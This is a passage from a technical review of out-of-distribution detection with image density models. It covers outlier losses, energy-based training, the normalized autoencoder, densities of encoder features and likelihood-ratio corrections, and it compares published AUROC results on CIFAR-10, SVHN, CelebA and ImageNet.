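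However, negative training does not guarantee low density for images the model never saw. The RealNVP trained to reject CelebA gave SVHN about the same density as CIFAR-10, and the one trained to reject SVHN did the same for CelebA. An ordinary classifier can also tell two known datasets apart without estimating a density.

### An outlier loss with a million varied images

Lowering density on a broader set of outside images during training helps. Kirichenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 while lowering the density it assigned to Tiny Images. The model then assigned higher density to CIFAR-10 than to any other benchmark dataset they tried.

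Schirrmeister and colleagues built on this with a new outlier loss and a random sample of one million Tiny Images. For each outlier $x_g$, they add the following term to the usual training loss:

$$L_o = -\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x_g)-\log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)}{T}\right)$$

The density $p_{\text{in}}$ comes from the model being trained, and $p_g$ comes from a second model of the same design trained only on Tiny Images. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two log densities into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the image came from Tiny Images rather than CIFAR-10. Log densities can easily differ by thousands of nats, so a temperature $T$ of 1,000 keeps this number away from 0 and 1. The weight $\lambda$, set to 6,000, determines how much the outliers count.

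The slope of the loss shows how hard it pushes. Differentiating with respect to the outlier's log density gives

$$\frac{\partial L_o}{\partial \log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)} = \frac{\lambda}{T}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)-\log p_g(x_g)}{T}\right)$$

Schirrmeister and colleagues started the CIFAR-10 model from a copy of the Tiny Images model, so the two densities are equal at first and the slope is 3. The slope falls to 1.6 once the outlier's log-density is 1,000 nats below its value under $p_g$, and to 0.04 at 5,000 nats, so the push fades gradually with no fixed cutoff. An outlier as smooth as a house number takes about 2.34 bits per dimension to encode under the Tiny Images model, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 3.4. The outlier's log-density must fall by roughly 2,260 nats to rank below the photograph's, and the slope is still about 0.6 there.

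The table gives the AUROC of the density itself for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and other scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues used the margin loss, which requires only that training images score higher than outliers by a set amount.

| Outside images | No outlier loss | Margin loss | Outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8% | 84.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 72.3% | 84.9% |
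| LSUN | 69.3% | 82.0% | 94.9% |

None of the three datasets served as the outlier set, so the outlier loss generalized to new datasets, which negative training on a single dataset failed to do. It also changed which images received the highest density. Among 120,000 Tiny Images, the top dozen under the ordinary Glow were blank or nearly blank, while most of the top dozen under the Glow with the outlier loss resembled CIFAR-10 images.

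Training becomes less stable because an outlier's log density can reach minus infinity in the computer's arithmetic. Schirrmeister and colleagues removed such images from each batch and skipped the batch if more than three quarters of its images would have been removed. The margin loss was even less stable, and its detection performance dropped substantially late in training.

### How much the outliers do on their own

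Schirrmeister and colleagues tested whether the density model was needed by training an ordinary convolutional classifier to tell CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images and using its output as the score. The classifier reached 93% against SVHN and LSUN and 89% against CIFAR-100. The density model trained with the outlier loss is about two points better on SVHN and LSUN and four points worse on CIFAR-100. A classifier trained with the outlier images can therefore achieve most of the improvement over plain maximum likelihood without estimating density.

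That makes the choice of outliers critical. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, and Schirrmeister and colleagues note that many of the remaining images would be valid members of their classes, particularly the classes of people in CIFAR-100. When Tiny Images supplies the outliers, the outlier loss lowers the density of those images while the ordinary loss raises it.

Five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are people, so they make up 5% of the training images. If they also make up 2% of the outliers (an invented figure) and each training step uses as many outliers as training images, then while the two models agree, the upward push on pictures of people is 0.05 and the downward push is 3 × 0.02, or 0.06. The model would therefore lower the density of a class it is supposed to learn. Consistent with this, the classifier trained to tell CIFAR-100 from Tiny Images does worse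 than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, with 73% against SVHN and 70% against CIFAR-10, though CIFAR-100 is also the more varied dataset.

Removing every outlier image that resembles the training classes would avoid the conflict but leave the model without examples close to the boundary. The outlier set has to cover a broad range of unexpected images while excluding acceptable ones, and for many applications nobody has such a set.

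### Lowering density on the model's own samples

Energy-based training needs no outlier set, because the model generates its own. An energy-based model assigns each image an energy $E_\theta(x)$, which can be the output of almost any network, and defines the density as

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{\Omega_\theta},\qquad \Omega_\theta=\int e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,dx$$

Low energy means high density. Nobody can compute $\Omega_\theta$ for images, but training only needs its gradient. Differentiating $\log\Omega_\theta$ gives minus the average gradient of the energy over samples from the model, so

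$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big]$$

Each training step of an energy-based model lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of the model's own samples. The two effects cancel when the samples have the same distribution as the training images.

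This formula is the gradient of ordinary maximum likelihood, so training with exact samples would leave the same misplaced density uncorrected. By the earlier estimate, Glow's total probability of generating a house number is about $10^{-307}$, so house numbers would never appear among the samples and their energy would never rise.

In practice the samples are not exact. The usual method is Langevin sampling, which starts from some image and repeatedly moves it towards higher density while adding noise $\epsilon_t$:

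$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x_t)+s\,\epsilon_t$$

A long chain with small steps produces samples from $p_\theta$ if the step size $\eta$ and the noise $s$ satisfy $s^2=2\eta$. Researchers often tune the two separately. If the steps are larger relative to the noise, the chain in effect samples from $p_\theta$ raised to a power $\beta=2\eta/s^2$ above one, which favours high density over large volume.

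Glow's bits-per-image figures give an idea of how much this could matter. The house numbers can be treated as roughly $2^{6{,}319}$ images with a probability of $2^{-7{,}339}$ each, and the model's ordinary samples as $2^{10{,}641}$ images with a probability of $2^{-10{,}641}$ each. Raising every probability to the power $\beta$ gives the house numbers a total weight of $2^{6{,}319-7{,}339\beta}$ and the ordinary samples $2^{10{,}641(1-\beta)}$. The house numbers outweigh the ordinary samples once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.31, and images of a single colour do so at about 1.20. A sampler with this bias could therefore find simple images that maximum likelihood does not suppress, and training could then suppress them.

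### The normalized autoencoder

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, show how much the choice of sampler matters. They start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code $z$ and then reconstructs the image from it. Autoencoders are popular detectors because people expect them to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, but they often reconstruct simple unfamiliar images well. Yoon and colleagues train the autoencoder as an energy-based model, with the reconstruction error as the energy, and call it a normalized autoencoder. The loss is the average error on training images minus the average error on the model's samples. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), which builds on this method, calls these two averages the positive and negative energy.

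Sampling uses two chains in sequence. The first searches the space of codes for ones whose decoded images have low energy. The second starts from the decoded image and continues in pixel space. This procedure easily finds any image that the decoder can produce and the autoencoder can reconstruct, including plain images. Training then makes the autoencoder worse at reconstructing them.

The table compares the AUROC that Yoon and colleagues measured for models trained on CIFAR-10. The earlier energy-based model is a feed-forward network by Du and Mordatch.

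| Model | Constant grey | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.0% | 7.4% | 63.9% |
| Glow | 38.4% | 26.0% | 41.9% |
| Earlier energy-based model | 19.2% | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.6% | 17.5% | 65.5% |
| Normalized autoencoder | 96.3% | 92.0% | 88.7% |

The plain and normalized autoencoders have identical architectures, so the rise from 17.5% to 92.0% on SVHN comes from training. This comparison by Yoon and colleagues shows that changing the training can overcome the bias of a fixed architecture, although they attribute the failures of Glow and PixelCNN++ to inductive bias.

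An experiment on MNIST isolates the effect of the sampler. Yoon and colleagues left one digit out of training, tested whether the model could detect it, and repeated this for all ten digits. With the two-stage sampler, the AUROC averaged 95.5%. Two standard alternatives use the same network and objective but start their chains elsewhere. Contrastive divergence, which averaged 67.9%, starts at training images and takes only a few steps, so it never reaches high-density regions far from them. Persistent contrastive divergence, which continues earlier chains and occasionally restarts from noise, averaged 68.2%. The plain autoencoder scored 67.7%, so energy-based training with either alternative barely improved detection.

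Yoon and colleagues did use some outside images: they chose the settings of the CIFAR-10 models by performance on MNIST digits padded to 32 by 32 pixels, the kind of simple image that usually causes trouble. They also had to train the network as a plain autoencoder first, then run both chains at every training step.

### Do energy-based models detect better in general?

In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) found no consistent advantage for energy-based models over a flow baseline on images and tables of measurements. They trained the same kind of convolutional network by three methods: contrastive divergence, which uses samples from Langevin chains; VERA, which gets its samples from a second network instead; and sliced score matching, which fits the slope of the log density without drawing samples. They reported average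 precision, which isn't comparable with AUROC, although both have a maximum of 100%.

Averaged over the datasets, contrastive divergence did 11.9% better than the flow, VERA did 4.3% better, and score matching did 4.3% worse. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the flow had an average precision of 31.6% and contrastive divergence 60.7%, but the latter had a spread of ±24.6 points between runs, which makes it hard to rely on. The results of Elflein and colleagues are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, because none of the three methods searches for high-density images as the normalized autoencoder does.

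Elflein and colleagues got larger gains by training the energy-based model on the features of a classifier, which improved average precision by about 50% with all three methods. Narrow layers inside the network improved average precision on real out-of-distribution images by 15% to 20% for models trained on CIFAR-10, much as bottlenecks had helped RealNVP on clothing. Adding class labels to the loss changed average precision by between −11% and +7%. With a heavy weight on classification, the density grew exponentially for inputs far from the data, where a detector needs it to be low.

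Energy-based models have since become much larger. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) trains a transformer on ImageNet with samples from 40 Langevin steps, using compute comparable to that of diffusion transformers of similar size. It demonstrates out-of-distribution detection as one use of the model. However, the energy applies to the compressed output of a pretrained autoencoder, and training also aligns the transformer's features on real images with those of a pretrained vision network. Good detection by such a model therefore wouldn't show whether the result came from the energy-based training or the pretrained networks.

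### Features instead of pixels

Elflein and colleagues got better results with classifier features, which suggests keeping maximum likelihood and changing its input. An encoder, usually a network trained for another task, turns each image into features. A density model learns the distribution of the training images' features and scores new images by the density of their features.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP with fully connected layers to model the density of image features from EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet produces 1,792 features per image.

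| Training set | Outside images | RealNVP on pixels | RealNVP on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |

The smaller number of dimensions doesn't explain the improvement, since 1,792 is more than half of 3,072. The asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN remains, though it is milder, with 73.3% in one direction and 99.98% in the other.

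An encoder trained on the in-distribution classes may do better on this pair. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a diffusion model to the features of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels. Its density reached 93.3% against SVHN. The encoder may not account for all of the 20-point difference, because the density model was also a diffusion model rather than RealNVP.

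Järve and colleagues tested the approach on OpenOOD, a collection of standard benchmarks that classes outside datasets as near or far by how closely they resemble the training set. The nearest-neighbour score in the table measures the distance from an image's features to the most similar training features, without using a density model.

| Training set | Outside images | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours | Simple Gaussian |
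|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.3% | 90.6% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.7% | 93.0% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 76.2% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.4% | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.2% | 81.6% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 63.8% | 93.2% | 77.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion density comes close to the best methods. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 ImageNet classes, it is barely better than guessing against the near datasets and does worse than even a Gaussian that treats the features as independent. The nearest-neighbour score does well there, so the features contain the necessary information, but the diffusion model doesn't capture it. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes or poorly trained.

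### How much does the encoder contribute?

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* fits the same kind of diffusion model to the features of nine encoders, so the encoders can be compared directly. The training distribution is ImageNet, and AUROC is averaged over four outside datasets, including close-up textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals.

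| Encoder | How it learned | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | fills in hidden parts of images | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| DINO | matches altered views of the same image | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | a larger version of the same idea | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| DeiT | class labels | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ViT | class labels | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| ResNet50d, convolutional | class labels | 83.2% | 89.7% |

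Switching encoders changes the density's AUROC by up to 31 points, while replacing the density with nearest neighbours changes the AUROC by less than seven. Also giving the diffusion model the class that ViT predicts raises its AUROC to 96.4%, slightly above the best competing method's 96.2%.

The cleanest comparison is between MAE and DINO, which have the same transformer architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet images without labels, yet differ by 23 points. MAE was trained to predict missing pixels, which is close to what an autoregressive model or a coupling layer does. Its features detect the textures well, at 89.1%, but rank iNaturalist images above ImageNet ones more often than not, at 41.4%. DINO was trained to produce similar features for differently cropped and coloured versions of an image, and many local details don't survive those changes. An encoder without convolution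 can therefore fail when it is trained to predict pixels, which suggests that the training task is itself a cause.

The convolutional encoders in the comparison score between 81.7% and 83.2%, but DeiT, a transformer, does no better. The paper suggests that the convolutional networks' features may need a more powerful density model because they contain 2,048 to 2,560 values, compared with 768 for ViT. Nearest-neighbour results of 85% to 90% on the same features support this.

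Medical images show the same dependence on the encoder. The paper's density model was trained on tissue samples without tumours and tested on whether it could detect tumours. Its AUROC was 89.4% with features from an encoder trained on tissue images and 61.3% with features that DINO had learned from everyday photographs.

Pretraining can also expose the encoder to images like those used to test out-of-distribution detection. ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 categories include many plants and animals. The iNaturalist images are outside the density model's training distribution, but the encoder was probably trained on similar images, with labels. Part of ViT's advantage may therefore resemble the benefit of training on an outlier set, although nobody labeled those images as outliers.

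When a density model is trained on good features, a better fit is more likely to improve its detection of outside images. In the paper's experiments on DINOv2 features, with depths, learning rates and training lengths chosen at random, the models that fitted held-out ImageNet images better also detected outside images better. On pixels, a better fit often failed to help. One possible reason is that outside images are spread more evenly in a good encoder's feature space than in pixel space, and a density threshold is ideal when they are spread uniformly. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes them uniform, but finding one requires knowing something about the outside images.

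Other work applies the earlier training methods to a network's features. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) trains an energy-based model on a classifier's features and matches or beats strong baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) fits a flow to a frozen network's features of street scenes, and makes its outliers by pasting objects from a general photo collection into them.

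### Requirements and costs

The AUROC figures below come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Training choice | What it needs | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative training | images from the dataset it should reject | clear separation | about 0.02 bits per dimension on clothing; other outside datasets can keep their high density |
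| Outlier loss | a large, varied outlier set with little overlap with the training classes, and a second density model | 95.5% | unstable training; lower density for any training class that is common among the outliers |
| Normalized autoencoder | a sampler that finds simple high-density images, and some outside images for choosing settings | 92.0% | two sampling chains at every training step; less realistic samples than specialized generators produce |
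| Density of ImageNet features | an encoder trained on ImageNet labels | 73.3% | no density for the pixels, and dependence on what the encoder learned |
| Density of CIFAR-10 classifier features | labels for the training images | 93.3% | about 200 minutes on one graphics processor for the density model, plus the classifier; no density for the pixels |

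## Can the local features shared by all images be removed from the score?

Outlier losses and energy-based training change which density a model learns. Another approach keeps maximum likelihood training but computes a different score from the trained model. If an image's log density comes mostly from local features that nearly all images share, subtracting the shared part should leave whatever the model learned from its own training set.

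### Subtracting a second model

Schirrmeister and colleagues estimate the shared part with a second density model, the Tiny Images model $p_g$ from their outlier loss. Their score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_g(x)}=\log p_{\text{in}}(x)-\log p_g(x)$$

Both models give a smooth image high density, so the effect of smoothness cancels out in the score. The score is high only if the density from the in-distribution model is high relative to the density from the general model.

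The ratio also avoids two problems with plain density. If both models are accurate, a threshold on the ratio is the ideal test for telling photographs from small pictures in general, rather than from random noise. The ratio also stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the change multiplies both densities of an image by the same factor.

Very little remains after the subtraction. The Tiny Images Glow encodes CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.41 bits per dimension, and the CIFAR-10 Glow, which started as a copy of it, at 3.36. The difference is about 150 bits per photograph, out of more than 10,000, so the rest has to cancel very precisely between the two models.

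The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with different second models. PNG counts as a model because the size of a compressed file implies a density.

| Second model | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| PNG compressor | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| Glow trained on Tiny Images | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images | 16.6% | 94.4% |

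Subtracting the log density of a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images from that of a Glow gives only 16.6%, whereas subtracting that of a second Glow trained on the same images gives 93.9%. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that PixelCNN++ encodes CIFAR photographs in far fewer bits than Glow does, but has a smaller advantage on house numbers. Subtracting its log density therefore penalizes photographs more than house numbers. Judging by the earlier comparison of a Glow and a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10, the extra penalty is about 250 bits per image, which exceeds the 150 bits on which the detector relies. The two models therefore need matching biases.

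The opposite mismatch, a PixelCNN++ minus a Glow, still reaches 94.8%, slightly better than two matching PixelCNN++ models. This mismatch happens to help because the advantage of PixelCNN++ on photographs raises their scores. It should not help against CIFAR-100, whose photographs benefit just as much, and there the mismatched pair reaches only 57.5%, compared with 63.5% for the matching pair.

With the ratio as the score, a Glow that started from the Tiny Images model and then trained on CIFAR-100 also detected outside images about 6% better than one trained on CIFAR-100 alone for twice as long. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute this to its greater similarity to the Tiny Images model.

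The best second model depends on the application. In a test on brain scans, the familiar images came from one type of magnetic resonance imaging and the outside images from three others. Plain density reached 53.3%, the ratio to the Tiny Images model 68.3%, and the ratio to a model of all four scan types 78.3%. That last model had already trained on the outside scan types, an advantage that a real detector may not have.

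### Using only Glow's final scale

Schirrmeister and colleagues avoided the second model by using only $c_3$, the final scale's contribution to Glow's log density, as the score. They chose $c_3$ because what Glow learns specifically from its training set appears mostly there.

| Score from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full density | 8.8% | 51.7% | 69.3% |
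| First scale only | 7.0% | 50.7% | 70.3% |
| Second scale only | 13.5% | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Final scale only | 92.9% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Ratio to the Tiny Images Glow, full density | 93.9% | 66.8% | 89.2% |

The final scale alone does nearly as well against SVHN as the ratio, without additional training. Combining the two by taking the ratio of the final scales lowers the AUROC to 83.6%. This makes sense if the shared local features are mostly in the earlier scales, since the second model then has little left to cancel.

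CIFAR-100 is a harder test because its photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 in everything except the objects they show. If removing local features left a score based on objects, that score should separate the two datasets, but the ratio's AUROC is only 66.8% and the final scale's is 60.0%. With the datasets swapped, the ratio's AUROC is 52.8%. Glow can represent the difference, since the outlier loss raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 84.9%. But it apparently doesn't learn enough about objects from ordinary training for either score to separate the datasets well.

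The highest-scoring images support the same conclusion. Among 120,000 Tiny Images, those with the highest ratio included some birds and planes, which are CIFAR-10 classes, but were also disproportionately blue.

### File sizes and noisy copies

Joan Serrà and colleagues had proposed the compressor as a second model. A file of $L(x)$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, so the log-likelihood ratio becomes

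$$\log_2 p_{\text{in}}(x)+L(x)$$

They reported 95.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN using Glow and the FLIF format, but Schirrmeister and colleagues learned from them that the CIFAR-10 images came from the training set. The 75.4% in the table above comes from a reimplementation with PNG and test images. The correction also harms detectors that already work. For a Glow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, it lowers the AUROC from 98.3% to 74.4%.

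The effect of the correction depends heavily on the compressor. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh measured PNG files at 5.87 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 5.68 for SVHN. Correcting for these sizes would remove only 0.19 of the 1.075 bits by which Glow's average score for SVHN exceeds its score for CIFAR-10, so SVHN would still rank higher on average. With FLIF, the sizes are 4.19 and 2.93, and the difference of 1.26 is just enough to reverse that ranking. The PNG files behind the 75.4% must have separated the datasets more clearly, perhaps because the encoder used different settings.

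This sensitivity might explain two contradictory results. For models trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN, Bomatter and colleagues found that a PNG correction lowered the AUROC from 17.9% to 7.7%, while Kim and Yoon found that it raised Glow's from 12.9% to 97.4%. The two groups also used different flows, so the encoder may not be the reason.

File size and density can also vary independently. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) scored single-colour images with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The files were all about the same size, but the log density ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. For images made of repeating colour patterns, file size varied a hundredfold with little change in density.

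Jie Ren and colleagues trained their second model on the original training images with some of the pixels randomly changed. They treat an image as a combination of a background, described by general statistics, and a meaningful part specific to the training distribution. The random changes destroy the meaningful part, so the second model should capture mainly the background. The ratio of the two models' densities should then isolate the meaningful part.

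Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC above 91% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the method has proved unreliable. Kim and Yoon's version with Glow, which alters a fifth of the pixels, reaches 84.8% on this pair. When they trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, the method lowered the AUROC from 99.2% to 10.8%. Umapathi and colleagues also got poor results with a simpler PixelCNN++ than Ren and colleagues used, and conclude that success depends on the architecture.

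### What distant pixels add

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh used their local autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from at most 24 nearby ones, as the second model. They assume that the full model is a product of the local model and an unknown non-local one:

$$p_{\text{full}}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{local}}(x)\,p_{\text{nl}}(x)}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A product suits the purpose better than an average because a convincing image needs both realistic texture and a sensible arrangement. If an image scores 0.9 for texture and 0.1 for arrangement, the product is 0.09, while the average is a misleading 0.5. Solving for the non-local model gives

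$$\log p_{\text{nl}}(x)=\log p_{\text{full}}(x)-\log p_{\text{local}}(x)+\log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking and nobody has to compute it. The score is again a log-likelihood ratio. Almost any pair of models can be written as such a product, so the equation defines what "non-local" means here and doesn't show that images really divide this way.

For autoregressive models, the score has a concrete meaning. Both densities are products of predictions, so their ratio is a sum over pixels:

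$$\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(x)}{p_{\text{local}}(x)}=\sum_{i,j}\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(x_{ij}\mid\text{all earlier pixels})}{p_{\text{local}}(x_{ij}\mid N_h(i,j))}$$

Each term measures how much a wider view improved the full model's prediction of the pixel. The wider view saves about 400 bits on an average CIFAR-10 photograph, about 60 on a CelebA face and none on a house number, based on the bits per dimension reported earlier.

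| Training set | Outside images | Full PixelCNN | Non-local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 11.3% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 60.2% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 7.4% | 100.0% |

The method needs no other dataset, and its two models have similar biases because both are PixelCNNs trained on the same images. The horizon $h$ has to stay small, because with a large enough $h$ the local model would match the full one and every image would score zero. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out CIFAR-100, saying it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so the non-local score has not been tested on the comparison where Glow's ratio did badly.

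### Comparing an image with a rearranged copy

Umapathi and colleagues get a similar effect from a single model by changing the image. They subtract the log density of a copy $x'$ whose neighbouring pixels mostly stay together but whose overall arrangement is wrong:

$$\log p(x)-\log p(x')$$

An upside-down face is still smooth and has the usual edges, but its eyes are below its nose. A PixelCNN++ trained on CelebA gives it lower density than the upright face. For traffic signs, which were not in the training data, turning the image upside down barely changes the density.

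"Stirring" adds up the differences for seven rotations and reflections of the image. "Shaking" does the same for nine ways of swapping its halves or quarters. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, stirring reaches about 95%. The reported results also use a filter that rejects images with very low plain density before the comparison. Stirring depends on images having a characteristic orientation, so it presumably works less well for satellite pictures or tissue samples, which look much the same from any direction.

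The corrections also improved detection with Glow and a VAE. Averaged over stirring and shaking, the AUROC on colour images rose by about 52% for PixelCNN++, 28% for Glow and 23% for the VAE, relative to plain density. A further test measured how much each model relies on nearby pixels by replacing the 3 by 3 neighbourhood of a pixel with random values and recording the loss of density. PixelCNN++ lost the most and the VAE the least, so the models that relied more on nearby pixels also gained more from the corrections. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, and the VAE also needed further corrections.

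### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon (2026) use the fact that noise lowers an image's density. Adding the same noise to every image would lower the density of photographs as well, so their method, SPEM, adds more of it to images that look unfamiliar. A ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet turns each training image into a list of features and stores it. For a new image, SPEM finds the largest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its features and the stored ones, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

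$$(1-\lambda)\,\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.4$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, a similarity of 0.95 gives noise of about 5 grey levels and a similarity of 0.80 gives about 20. The score is the flow's log density for the noisy image. With Glow and a slightly smaller $\alpha$, SPEM raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 8.1% to 97.7%. The table shows the results with ResFlow.

| Score, ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA |
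|---|---|---|
| Plain density | 2.6% | 63.5% |
| SPEM | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Density of the noise alone, without the image | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone, without the flow | 99.5% | 98.9% |

The detector works slightly better if it discards the image and scores only the noise, whose strength depends on $\lambda$. Removing the flow as well improves it slightly more. On these pairs, the ImageNet classifier detects the out-of-distribution images, and the flow only converts a noise level into a density. Kim and Yoon therefore don't claim that SPEM outperforms similarity.

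To show that the flow can contribute, they replaced the real similarities with random values that separate the datasets only moderately. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, these values reached 75.9% alone and 81.6% with SPEM. But that flow's plain density already reaches 99.7%, so the experiment doesn't show that a flow trained on photographs would help detect house numbers.

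### Testing the noise that a flow produces

Kirichenko and colleagues saw the outlines of digits in a flow's latent vectors, a structure that the Gaussian density ignores. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of structure directly. The method maps an image back to noise with a continuous normalizing flow and treats the 3,072 latent values as independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so one image is a large enough sample for a statistical test.

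They calculate two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic, $S_{\text{AD}}$, sorts the values and measures how far their distribution departs from a Gaussian. The other, $S_{\text{CV}}$, detects patterns across positions by using a Fourier transform to measure the power at each frequency:

$$S_{\text{CV}}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the power}}{\text{mean power}}$$

For independent Gaussian values, this ratio is close to 1. A repeating pattern such as a checkerboard concentrates power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. For each statistic, the method computes the fraction of held-out images from the training distribution that have a lower value than the test image. It uses the larger fraction as the score. The held-out images also set the threshold for any desired false-alarm rate, so the method needs no outside data or second model.

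| Training set | Outside images | Log density | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 98.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 91.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 98.6% |

Unlike the PNG correction, the method still works in the direction where density alone already works. Its score also has little relation to PNG file size within CIFAR-10. However, it is much worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and it raises false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large areas of constant background, because those areas remain visible in the latent noise. Bomatter and colleagues think the flow's convolutional U-Net is probably responsible, but they did not try another architecture.

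### Does the preference for simple images remain?

Lu and colleagues object that a correction can improve detection without removing the preference for simple images. Following Serrà and colleagues, they combined Glow's log density with JPEG complexity and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the result. This ranking correlates at 0.98 with the ranking from an uncorrected PixelCNN++ and at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. They argue that the correction can move the boundary between two datasets without changing the underlying order of the images.

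The corrected score's correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity is suspiciously high. Cancelling JPEG simplicity should weaken this correlation, but the uncorrected PixelCNN++ reaches only 0.90. Lu and colleagues don't give the formula for their correction, but they define JPEG complexity as negative file size, so larger values mean simpler images. If they added this quantity to the log density, they strengthened the score's preference for simple images instead of cancelling it. They also report no AUROC for the corrected score, so their experiment doesn't show that detection improved.

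Bomatter and colleagues provide better evidence for the same objection. They tested two older methods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A typicality test reached an AUROC of 79.0%, and DoSE, which checks whether the log density and its latent and volume terms all have familiar values, reached 80.2%. Both did far better than plain density, but their scores still depended strongly on PNG file size. Most of the 150 images that each method rated as most foreign were CIFAR-10 photographs, many of them very plain. A method can therefore greatly improve AUROC while its score still depends heavily on how simple an image is.
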